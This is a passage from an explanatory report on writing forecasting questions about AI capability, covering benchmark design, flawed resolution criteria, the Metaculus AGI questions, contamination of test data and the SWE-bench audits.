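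Anyone can check a score on the public games by replaying them, but a resolver has to trust the foundation for scores on the private ones. The question also needs to name the harness and the version of the scoring rules, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records a switch in April from scoring against the second-best player to scoring against the median.

### Discovering rules and being told them

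DiG-bench includes a useful control for prior ability. Its 70 text games have hidden rules and goals that the player has to discover by experimenting. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. The player sees a short string of characters and responds with single-character actions, so vision hardly matters. The score is the number of games won, and exploring doesn't lower it as long as the player stays within a step limit.

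At least one person beat each game on the first attempt, though many of the players were keen puzzle-solvers. Opus 5, the strongest model that Battleday and colleagues tested on the full set, won 50 games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18. When the researchers then gave Gemini a short description of each game's rules and winning condition in the prompt, but no advice on strategy, it won 69.

Gemini's result was 26 per cent when it had to discover unfamiliar rules and 99 per cent when it was given them in writing, so most of its failures evidently came from not discovering the rules. Forecasters might call either ability "learning quickly from the prompt". A question about in-context learning should therefore specify what the prompt will contain.

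Counting actions would not have revealed this weakness, because on the levels that both Gemini and people beat, Gemini averaged 46 actions and people averaged 49. A resolver could rerun the 21 public games but would have to rely on the benchmark's owners for the other 49 games. Most published results also come from a single run per game.

### Improvement over repeated attempts

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tests whether a system improves as it works through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules from ARC-AGI-1. Each rule appears eight times, always with a new grid and often after a long gap. The system loses one point for each wrong answer and each demonstration, with a limit of eight of each, and 16 points for failing a puzzle. The researchers then repeat the run, wiping the system's memory before every puzzle.

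They calculate the share learned as

L = (U₀ − U) / (U₀ − U*).

U is the average percentage of the 16 points that the system used per puzzle, and U₀ is the same figure for the run with wiped memory. U* is the figure for a system with perfect memory, which would use as many points as the wiped run when each rule first appears and none after that. Suppose the wiped run averages 50 per cent, both overall and on first appearances. A system with perfect memory would use points on only 25 of the 200 puzzles, so U* is 6.25 per cent. If U is 15 per cent, then L = (50 − 15)/(50 − 6.25) = 0.8.

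A system can get a high L by remembering old rules, without getting any faster at learning new ones. The researchers therefore freeze the system after the 200 puzzles and test it on 100 puzzles with familiar rules and 100 with unfamiliar ones. With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, storing old demonstrations and replaying them cut spending by 37 per cent on familiar rules but did not cut it on unfamiliar ones. Updating the model's weights between puzzles cut spending by 57 per cent on familiar rules and 29 per cent on unfamiliar ones.

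The 29 per cent figure is the closest to a direct measure of metalearning, but the accounting problem affects it too. The model improved by imitating a stronger model that had expert guidance on how to play, and the score does not count the stronger model's experience. Wiping the memory also leaves the pretraining in place, so the comparison covers only what the system learnt during the test.

All the benchmark's existing tasks are public, so Lenton and colleagues check outside submissions by running the submitted code on 50 private rules. A resolver could use those results, but would need them for both the ordinary run and the wiped-memory run. The published figures also come from one fixed order of puzzles, and a question writer would do better to require several orders.

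## Writing a question that resolves on the right event

People who write forecasting questions usually care about one event but have to put a different one in the resolution criteria. They may want to know whether AI systems can learn most office jobs from a few examples, but the criteria will name something easier to check, such as a score on a particular test by a particular date. Careless wording makes the two events differ more.

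### How the wording goes wrong

In 2019 a team called Parallel Forecast released 76 questions about AI progress, after finding serious flaws in most earlier attempts, including many of their own. Their guide, *Best practices for question writing*, sorts these flaws into types.

Ambiguity is the simplest problem. The guide lists "hardcoded knowledge" as an ambiguous term, and the term also appears in a sample question about when an agent that uses no hardcoded knowledge will be superhuman at Angry Birds. In this video game, the player fires birds from a slingshot at flimsy buildings. An agent clearly has some hardcoded knowledge if its developers wrote a rule that locates the slingshot on the screen. It is less clear whether an agent has any if its developers only chose a type of neural network that suits images. This is the problem of priors from Chollet's formula, and a resolver would have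 to answer it yes or no.

A question is underspecified if its criteria don't cover every possible outcome. Suppose a question resolves "yes" if a reputable journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than people do. If an article found that the software was better at transcribing HR meetings but worse at nearly everything else, the resolver couldn't determine the answer from the criteria.

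A question resolves spuriously when its criteria are met in a way the writer never intended. For example, a question about whether a government will nationalise an AI lab could resolve "yes" if the US government took over Ford to rescue car manufacturing, because Ford also had a research division for self-driving cars.

More careful wording can fix many of these problems, but it helps less with trivial pathways, where the outcome depends mainly on something unrelated to the question's subject. The Angry Birds question has this flaw too. The game had a yearly AI competition, but few people were interested in it, and performance had even declined in some years. A forecaster would therefore do best to ignore the game's difficulties, such as predicting how a tower will fall, and estimate whether anyone with enough money and skill would try.

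Another of the guide's examples asks how sample efficient the best Dota 2 agent will be in 2020, meaning how little practice it will need. The answer depended largely on whether OpenAI decided to build a successor to OpenAI Five. If it didn't, the record would stay the same, and a reader might conclude that learning algorithms had stopped improving.

One of Parallel Forecast's own questions was about a neural network scoring 70 per cent on a school mathematics exam. Its remedy was to let a council of experts resolve the question "yes" if they were confident that a competent lab could build such a system. The team conceded that this left another problem, often called the winner's curse. Suppose 20 labs enter systems that would each average 65 per cent over many versions of an exam, and luck gives each result a standard deviation of about 3 points. On average, the best of the 20 results will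 be 70.6 per cent, so the question would probably resolve "yes" even though none of the systems is that good.

The last flaw the guide describes that is important here is a badly chosen threshold. The date when AI can do 100 per cent of jobs may be far later than the date when it can do 99.999 per cent, because of a few unusual occupations. A threshold can also be so extreme that everyone agrees on the answer. The guide's example is whether global investment in AI research will stay below $100 trillion. Every sensible forecaster would say yes, so their scores would be almost identical.

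### How much a "yes" is worth

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, gave two conditions for a good indicator in a 2018 research agenda. Let E be the important event, including cases where it has nearly happened, and let Y be a "yes" resolution. An accurate indicator has

P(Y | E) ≈ 1 and P(not Y | not E) ≈ 1.

The first condition means that the question nearly always resolves "yes" if the event happens, and the second means that it almost never does if the event doesn't happen. Spurious resolutions violate the second condition. Trivial pathways can violate either. A lab may be able to build the Angry Birds agent but choose not to, which violates the first condition, or it may reach a target by working on it so narrowly that nothing else improves, which violates the second.

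Suppose E is that some AI system can learn unfamiliar office tasks as quickly as a new employee by 2030, and Y is that a system scores 85 per cent on a certain benchmark by then. A reader thinks that P(E) = 0.3, that P(Y | E) = 0.95 and that P(Y | not E) = 0.4, because developers might train for the benchmark. If the question resolves "yes", Bayes' theorem gives

P(E | Y) = (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.285 / 0.565 ≈ 0.50.

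So a "yes" only raises the reader's estimate from 30 per cent to about 50. A "no" would be much more informative, lowering it to about 3 per cent. Raising P(Y | E) from 0.95 to 1 would hardly help, since the estimate after a "yes" would still be only 52 per cent. Reducing P(Y | not E) from 0.4 to 0.05 would raise that estimate to 89 per cent. For a question like this one, the writer should spend most of their effort ruling out ways the criteria could be met without the event happening.

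The forecast can mislead people well before the question resolves. Someone who shares the reader's beliefs should put the probability of a "yes" at 0.565, and anyone who takes that figure as the chance of E will nearly double it. In principle the reader can work backwards:

P(E) = [P(Y) − P(Y | not E)] / [P(Y | E) − P(Y | not E)].

The figures above give P(E) = 0.165/0.55 = 0.3. This estimate is very sensitive to P(Y | not E), which nobody can measure in advance. Setting P(Y | not E) to 0.3 gives P(E) = 0.41, and setting it to 0.5 gives 0.14.

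### Four criteria for "weakly general" AI

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is a Metaculus question with four tests, and about 1,800 people have predicted a date for it. An older version used the same tests under a more ambitious title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, so the change of title made only the intended event more modest. Under the older wording, a single system has to pass all four tests, and a typical college-educated person should find them all easy.

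The system must reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test, judges exchange messages with a program and a person and try to tell which is which. The prize's organisers never awarded the silver medal and stopped holding the contest after 2019, so someone would have to stage an equivalent and decide how long the conversations last and how many passes count as "reliably". *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) rates this the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one. A judge could also identify most chatbots by asking how to make a chemical weapon, because they would refuse to answer. The system would then fail because of its developer's policy, however capable it was.

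It must also score at least 90 per cent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the Winogrande dataset. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve. For example, in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader must infer that "it" is the trophy. This criterion is the easiest to check because it specifies a public dataset and a minimum score.

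The third criterion requires the system to score at or above the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, using only images of the exam pages. The older wording allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. It also allowed other mathematics problems if they were "arguably distinct" from SAT exams, so a resolver would have to decide whether commercial practice papers qualify.

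The limit on SAT exams was meant to make the question about generalisation, by stopping a system from passing after seeing hundreds of near-identical papers. It was almost impossible to check because developers rarely disclose their training data. Commenters on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, also doubted that anyone would remove SAT questions just to satisfy Metaculus. A later copy of the Metaculus question leaves the limit out. Forum users were still quoting the limit after mid-2024, so Metaculus probably removed it later than that, but it does not seem to have published a reason. Removing the limit made the criterion easier to check and turned it into an ordinary test score.

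Finally, the system must learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen image, using the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. The 100-hour limit applies only to this game, so a developer could first train the system on any number of similar games. A language model's training data may also include a walkthrough. It is unclear from the criterion whether the system has to visit all 24 rooms in one attempt or can visit them over many.

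One "unified" system must pass all four tests, and it must be able to, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe its progress during the game. In the older wording, this requirement is meant to exclude a set of specialised programs cobbled together. It would not obviously exclude a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on Winograd schemas, SAT mathematics and Montezuma's Revenge. The model would use the same weights for all the tasks and could talk about them, yet it might be no better than before at anything else. In Dafoe's terms, P(Y | not E) could be quite high.

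### Why the question is still open

Many people think AI has met most of these criteria. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) describes a February post in which Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four as met, with only the Atari game left. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT.

That tally combines results from three different models, but the question requires a single system. One of the three results also looks doubtful. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-3 scored close to 90 per cent on the original Winograd schemas but only 77.7 per cent on Winogrande, the harder set that the criterion gives as its example. A current model, much stronger than GPT-3, could probably pass all three tests, but somebody still has to run them on one system, or its developers have to state credibly that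 it would pass.

Montezuma's Revenge is the obstacle people mention most. One bettor on the Manifold market chose "no" because of that game and the requirement for a unified system. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, which describes tests of an OpenAI agent that can operate a computer, argues that the question "seems resolved in spirit since 2020", when GPT-3 and the game-playing system Agent57 appeared. The article also lists a two-hour Turing test among the criteria, but that requirement belongs to a stricter Metaculus question. Some forecasters have probably confused the two questions too, since even someone who had studied the question this closely did.

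A lab would gain little from showing that its flagship model can play a 1980s platform game under these conditions, so the date may depend on whether an enthusiast or a research group arranges a demonstration. This is the trivial pathway of the Angry Birds example. The resolution date could also have already passed, because it is the day when the successful system and its capabilities were first publicly described, even if people only later judge that it met the criteria. If they disagree about whether it did, the question's author and two experts vote.

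The Manifold market had a looser standard. Its creator said he would resolve it "yes" if he believed that AI had reached "weak AGI" and most industry experts agreed. He said he expected AI to reach that point but was betting on "no" because he doubted that the experts would recognise it. He was therefore forecasting a ruling that was partly his own, and readers could learn little from his bet about what AI would be able to do.

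The median forecast on Metaculus has moved back and forth. It was 18 October 2025 when the Manifold market opened, 19 April 2027 at the end of August 2025, and 17 October 2027 on Anthony's page two months later. A copy of Metaculus's question list from mid-2026 gives 3 September 2027, with the middle half of the probability between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. Another copy, dated 26 July 2026, gives 23 August 2028, so it is hard to say which way the median moved this year. The question is still open in both copies.

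AI systems improved rapidly over this period, yet the expected date is now two or three years later than when the Manifold market opened. One explanation is that forecasters had expected even faster progress. Another is that they were increasingly forecasting whether anyone would stage the tests. A reader who wants to know about AI capabilities would need to distinguish between these explanations, but can't do so from the published median.

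### The stricter question

Metaculus also asks when the first "general AI system" will arrive. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces its criteria, which at least some humans, though not necessarily typical ones, should be able to meet. Again, a single system has to do everything:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions and try to unmask it
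- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 car, or something equivalent, from written instructions and with suitable robotic hardware
- average at least 90 per cent on a large question-and-answer dataset, with at least 75 per cent on every subject
- solve at least 90 per cent of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, counting only its first answer to each.

These criteria are more precise in several places. The length of the Turing test is fixed and a single demonstration is enough, so nobody has to decide what "reliably" means. But they don't limit practice or training data, so a system could pass the stricter question's written tests after any amount of preparation. The weaker question was meant to limit how much experience a system could have with SAT exams and Montezuma's Revenge.

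The requirement of 75 per cent on every subject in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, is badly chosen. When researchers rechecked a sample in 2024, they found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions, including wrong answers in the key. A system that knew virology perfectly might therefore score below 75 per cent on that subject, and the forecasting question would stay open because of mistakes in the test.

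People have criticised the stricter question as both too hard and too easy. An AI system that could do all office work but could not control a robot's hands would transform the economy without meeting the criteria. A system might also pass all four tests and be unable to do anything that took longer than an afternoon. In a small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put the probability of "yes" at 76 per cent. The market will resolve according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the successful system AGI. Both objections can be right, because Dafoe's two conditions are independent and a question can fail both.

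In October 2025, the median forecast for this question was June 2033. The two copies from 2026 give medians of 8 November 2030 and October 2032. Neither copy shows the question as resolved.

Differences in wording can move such dates much further than this. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, cite a survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second event also requires employers to deploy the machines, but 69 years is a long time for that to take. Even with a fixed definition, changing the question's framing shifted the estimates by 10 to 15 years. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check forecasters' calibration.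 The "weakly general AI" question has been open for more than six years and is still unresolved.

### Questions that resolved cleanly

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, avoided most of these problems in a contest his group launched in August 2021. Forecasters predicted the best published score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. They gave a probability distribution over possible scores, so Steinhardt didn't have to choose a threshold. To resolve a question, he only had to find the best result published by the deadline.

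The forecasts for the two language benchmarks were much too low. For MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the forecasters' central estimate for June 2022 was 12.7 per cent, and the actual record was 50.3 per cent. For MMLU, they expected 57.1 per cent, and the record was 67.5 per cent. A year later, GPT-4 held the MMLU record at 86.4 per cent. Forecasters on the Metaculus questions have never had the chance to learn from such large, undisputed errors.

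Even here, the outcome depended heavily on the deadline. Google published the record MATH result on the day the question resolved. If it had published a day later, the outcome would have been much lower, and forecasters who looked far too cautious might have looked too optimistic.

The MATH result is harder to interpret as a measure of generalisation. Google built Minerva by training an existing language model, PaLM, further on scientific papers and web pages that contained mathematics. PaLM scored 8.8 per cent on MATH. Minerva scored 33.6 per cent when it gave one answer to each problem, and 50.3 per cent when Google generated many answers and took the most common one. So a large part of the improvement came from giving the system more mathematics to learn from, which is one of the two ways Chollet describes of raising a score without improving generalisation. Minerva still had to solve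 problems that differed from its training examples, which takes some generalisation, but the forecasting question's resolution didn't depend on how much.

Another of Steinhardt's benchmarks came closer to testing how systems handle a change in the kind of input. Systems had to classify small photographs that had been subtly altered to fool them, and progress was slower than the forecasters expected. One image benchmark is weak evidence, but this result counts against reading the jump on MATH as a sign that AI was generalising better in general.

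## When test material reaches the training data

Contamination happens when test items, or close copies of them, reach a system before or during a test. The system can then recall answers it should have worked out, so its score overstates how well it handles new cases. The size of the overstatement depends on how much of the test leaked and how much the leak helped.

### How much a leak adds to a score

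Let c be the share of test items that leaked, a the system's accuracy on clean items and m its accuracy on leaked ones. The observed score is

S = (1 − c)a + cm.

Suppose 20 per cent of the test items leaked, and the system answers 60 per cent of the clean items and 95 per cent of the leaked ones correctly. Its overall score is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 95 = 67 per cent. A forecasting question with a threshold of 65 per cent resolves "yes", although the system scores only 60 per cent on clean items. A leak of about 14 per cent of the items would have been enough to reach the threshold.

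Leaked test items raise the score by c(m − a), where c is the share of items that leaked, m is the system's accuracy on them, and a is what its accuracy on them would have been without the leak. This increase is close to zero if the system would have got those items right anyway. Contamination can therefore inflate scores most on tests that are still hard for AI, which are the tests forecasters usually ask about.

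A resolver would need to know *c* and *m* to recover *a* from the published score, and usually knows neither. The formula also assumes that the leaked items are as hard as the others, and that the leak doesn't help with items that stayed secret. The second assumption is reasonable for a stolen answer key but not for some less obvious kinds of leak.

### Copies and paraphrases

Verbatim copies are the easiest leak to find. Developers look for long stretches of text that appear in both the test and the training data. OpenAI searched for matching runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and matching strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. Outsiders usually can't repeat these searches because companies rarely release their training data.

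Olmo 3 is an exception because its developers publish its training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found that one of its training sets contained at least 49.5 per cent of the test items in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had filtered its data and reported a ZebraLogic score. It has since fixed the error, which outsiders would probably never have found if the data had been secret.

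Reuel and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers make filtering easier by encrypting the items and adding a unique identifier to them. But an identifier only helps if developers search for it and people who repost the items include it.

A paraphrase or translation of a test item may share no long run of words with the original. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. For example, one problem in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo's training data included a function that does the same thing but shares almost no code with the benchmark's answer.

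To find such pairs, the researchers used a model that turns texts into lists of numbers, which are similar when the texts have similar content. They retrieved the closest training items for each test item and had a language model judge whether they were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76 per cent of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks. Standard filters missed most of these duplicates. Together, the filters removed 11 per cent of those for CodeForces and less than 1 per cent of those for MBPP. The best single filter removed 6.5 per cent of those for CodeForces.

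The researchers also tested whether semantic duplicates raise scores. They trained three small models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of the examples replaced by duplicates of items from one half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored 13 to 17 points higher than the clean ones on that half and 10 to 11 points higher on the other half. So a leak can also raise a, the accuracy on items that didn't leak, and the formula will then understate the leak's effect on the score.

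Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation because the gains mostly didn't extend to a related benchmark of detective puzzles. That comparison is weak for Olmo, which scored 28 per cent on the puzzles when guessing would have scored about 24. Qwen3 improved on them modestly. Part of Olmo's 11-point gain on the uncopied half came from the clean version getting worse during training.

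The researchers describe their contamination rate, four duplicates of each copied item per 10,000 examples, as realistic. However, they estimated it from MBPP and found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data they searched. The experiment is good evidence that semantic duplicates can raise scores on items nobody leaked, but it doesn't measure how much they have raised the scores of commercial models.

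### Answers found during the test

A system that can search the web may find the answers during the test, even if its developers carefully filtered the training data. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that search and read web pages over many steps before answering. Their tests used six medical benchmarks, some of which draw on exam questions widely copied online.

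On one of these, MedMCQA, an agent called Tongyi DeepResearch opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 24 per cent of the questions. The published counts imply that it got about 95 per cent of those questions right and about 85 per cent of the rest. By the formula, the leak accounts for 0.24 × (0.95 − 0.85), or 2.4 points, of its 87.3 per cent score. The leak accounts for less if widely copied questions are easier than average, because the agent would then have got more of them right without it.

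A much larger leak can have even less effect. On another benchmark, MedQA, Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing the question and answer for 60 of 100 questions. It scored 99 per cent with search and 97 per cent without, and some of that two-point gain may have come from legitimate sources. The 97 per cent may itself be inflated, because MedQA has been public since 2021 and Gemini could have seen the questions in training.

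Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4 per cent. This figure appears to come from 149 questions in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. The Tongyi agent got 24.8 per cent of them right, but only 20.8 per cent of those for which its searches returned no suspicious links. Yet the researchers detected a page with the answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could account for at most two points of the four-point difference. The rest might be because the questions with suspicious links were easier.

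Evaluators can detect this kind of leak by reading the record of searches and pages, if the developer provides one. Wang and colleagues could do this for the Tongyi agent, but for commercial agents they had only the final answers, summaries and lists of visited pages. Blocking a few websites isn't enough to prevent such leaks, because test questions also circulate on forums and revision sites.

An agent called Valyu had no leaks on MedQA, probably because it searched curated medical sources. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from abstracts in the PubMed database, its leakage rate was 78 per cent. Looking up the relevant article would count as research for a doctor, so a question writer needs to say which sources a system may use.

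### Practice tasks and choosing by score

Developers can prepare for a secret test by writing or generating tasks that resemble its items, without obtaining the items themselves. ARC's first two versions were vulnerable to this because their public tasks show what the private ones look like. The winners of the 2025 competition openly prepared this way, using artificial puzzles.

It is harder to tell what the large AI companies did. According to ARC Prize, all four major labs reported ARC scores when they released models in 2025, so they had a reason to prepare. *ARC Prize 2025* argues that the reasoning of leading models still depends on how well their training covers a subject, and that this has created "new forms of benchmark contamination". A private test set keeps models from memorising its items, but it doesn't stop them from becoming familiar with that type of puzzle. ARC Prize also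 sees some risk of an ordinary leak, because it has to send its 120 "semi-private" tasks to a company's servers to score a commercial model.

CompressARC, a competition entry, had no such preparation. It starts with random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It solved at least 20 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 but only 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 per cent in late 2025. Practice on similar puzzles might explain some of that difference, but Opus also learnt from vast amounts of other text and code, and nobody outside Anthropic can separate the two effects. Even if outsiders had the training data, searching it for the test items could miss such practice, because generated puzzles needn't copy them.

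Developers can also inflate a score without training on anything related to the test, by trying many versions of a system and releasing the one that scores best. This is the winner's curse again, within a single company. The gain may be smaller than in a contest between labs, because versions of one system tend to fail the same items. This method is the hardest to detect, because it leaves no trace in the training data and the company need not publish the rejected versions.

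### Checking a score from outside

People without access to the training data can write a new test that closely matches the old one and compare models' scores on the two. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems from 2021. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models.

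The new problems closely matched the old ones. Annotators trying to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Other annotators solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones, so the new set may have been slightly easier.

Some models nevertheless scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, including nearly every version in the Phi and Mistral families. The gap between the two tests should be roughly c(m − a), the share of problems that leaked multiplied by how much the leak raised accuracy on them, so we can't work out from the gap alone how much leaked. Phi-2's drop of 6 points could mean that 15 per cent of the problems leaked and the leak raised its accuracy on them by 40 points, or that 60 per cent leaked and it raised accuracy by 10. Phi-2 still solved over half of the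 new problems, so it was not just reproducing memorised answers.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a likelihood test, which relies on the fact that a language model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on. Models that gave GSM8k a higher probability tended to have larger drops on GSM1k, but the relationship was loose, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. A high probability can also mean that the text is ordinary, as many arithmetic problems are. Likelihood tests don't need the training data, but companies often withhold the probabilities, and the tests are likely to miss a model that trained on paraphrases of the test questions.

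The leading models of 2024 scored about the same on both sets. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these models may have seen GSM8k but had learnt enough arithmetic to do well without it. In the Mistral family, only the largest model showed no drop, and it seems unlikely that Mistral filtered the data for that model alone.

The MuSR experiments suggest a less reassuring explanation. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of MuSR, its accuracy rose from 66 per cent to about 88 on that half and 87 on the other. If a new test matched MuSR as closely as the two halves match each other, the model's scores on MuSR and the new test would differ by only about one point, even though the training had raised its MuSR score by more than 20. The closer the match, the more likely the new test is to miss the inflation. But if the match is poor, a lower score on the new test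 might only mean it is harder.

Another method compares a model's results on items published before and after its cutoff date, when its training data supposedly end. This requires no access to the data, but the date must be accurate. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found signs that stated cutoffs can be wrong. Asked when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had met in 2023, a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it did not know. When told that its cutoff was November, it correctly answered 15 November. The answer may have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a possible visit in October, but developers can also add data after the stated cutoff, such as users' ratings of answers.

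The release date is a safer limit, as long as nobody changes the model or gives it newer information in its prompt. Web search can also return later information, even when restricted by date. Paleka and colleagues limited a search to the first nine months of 2024 and got a page dated January 2024 about a Nobel Prize announced that October. Newer items may also be harder for reasons unrelated to contamination. Some benchmarks now use secret or recently written items, which reduces these problems but doesn't remove them.

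### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench shows how hard it can be to separate contamination from other faults in a test. Each task gives a system a bug report or feature request from one of 12 public Python projects, along with the code as it was before a programmer resolved the issue. The system's change must pass tests that the system can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of programming ability.

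In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. Engineers had re-examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model couldn't solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. The most common flaw was a test that depended on details missing from the task description. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", so correct solutions that used any other name failed.

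These 82 or so flawed tasks make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark. A system that failed all of them could score at most 84 per cent, and the record was already 80.9 per cent.

The flaws also helped to expose contamination, because a system might pass a flawed task only by using a detail that the description left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning included the fact that Django, the software the task involved, had added it around version 4.1. This doesn't prove that the model was trained on the task, because Django's release notes are public and a human programmer could have read them too.

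For more direct evidence, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of a fix or task description from memory, and Gemini needed only the task's ID. Because GPT-5 had access to the correct fixes, OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed too much. This method can show that a model has seen a task, but a model that fails to reproduce any details may still have seen it.

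OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks each model could reproduce. Without an estimate of c, nobody can work out what the published scores would have been on clean tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's questioning method had found some contamination there too, but less, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. About five months later, in July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a second audit. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In one review, AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the tasks to be broken. In another, human engineers judged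 249 to be broken. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken.

OpenAI withdrew the recommendation because of these broken tasks rather than leaks. But if none of the broken tasks could be passed honestly, the highest honest score would be about 70 per cent, 10 points below the record. Overly lenient tests could explain some of the gap, since reviewers called them the main fault in 4 to 9 per cent of the benchmark. Systems may also have guessed what the stricter tests required. Having seen the original fixes in training would raise scores too, and we can't distinguish these explanations using the published figures.

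### Where practice becomes contamination

Some people think much of this worry is misplaced. Students practise on past exam papers, and a company that wants software to process invoices doesn't mind if it learnt from similar invoices. Spiesberger and colleagues raise this objection to their own work. If developers can train systems on every common task, the systems may be very useful even if their generalisation is shallow. They reply that developers should then say that they are doing this, and that such a system may still fail on tasks unlike anything in its training.

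The objection is fair if a forecast is about invoices. For a forecast about unfamiliar tasks, someone has to decide how much practice is acceptable. Take the Python exercise about flattening a nested list. Before the test, a model might train on

- the exercise itself
- a French translation of it
- a different exercise with the same solution
- a textbook chapter on nested lists
- a general Python course.

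Nearly everyone would call the first item contamination and the last one education, but people don't agree on where to draw the line between them. Spiesberger and colleagues would count the first three, plus any more general problem whose solution covers the exercise. By that standard, every item in MBPP has a duplicate in Olmo's training data. This isn't very surprising, since MBPP consists of basic exercises and any large collection of code will contain similar ones.

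We could instead judge practice by its effects, and call it contamination only if it raises the score on one benchmark without raising scores on related ones. Semantic duplicates of MBPP are contamination if we judge them by their content. But training on them also raised Olmo's score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55 to 67 per cent, so judged by their effects, they taught the model something more general. The answer also depends on which related benchmark the evaluator picks, because gains are more likely to carry over to a similar test than to a distant one.

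A forecasting question could require a system to reach a set score on both a main benchmark and a related one, but developers could train their systems for both. The question could instead forbid training on "similar" tasks. Developers rarely disclose their data, though, so a resolver would struggle to check this, as with Metaculus's old limit on SAT exams in training data. Access to the data wouldn't settle every case either. Spiesberger and colleagues compared their automated judge's answers with their own labels for some pairs of programming problems. The judge missed 30 per cent of the CodeForces pairs in which they thought one problem covered only part of the other.

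## When the benchmark or its rules change before the forecast resolves

A forecasting question can stay open for years, and the people who run its benchmark usually change the test in that time. They correct wrong answers, add harder tasks and switch to new software. Any of these changes can move a score across the question's threshold even if the AI system stays the same.

### What a score depends on

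Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, puts everything that can change into one equation. The work is a single-author preprint from August. A score is

Y(m, b, v, p, r, j, t) = h(b, v)[θ(m, t); p, r, j] + ε.

Y is the observed score of model m on version v of benchmark b. The protocol p covers the prompts and the harness, which is the software around the model during a test, including its tools and memory. The budget r is how much computation the model may use, j is the judge or grading rule, and t is the date. θ is the ability people want to know about, h converts that ability into a score under those conditions, and ε is noise. Costa uses the equation to keep track of these factors, not to estimate θ. Its main lesson is that a rise in Y is good evidence of a rise in θ only if everything else stayed the same.

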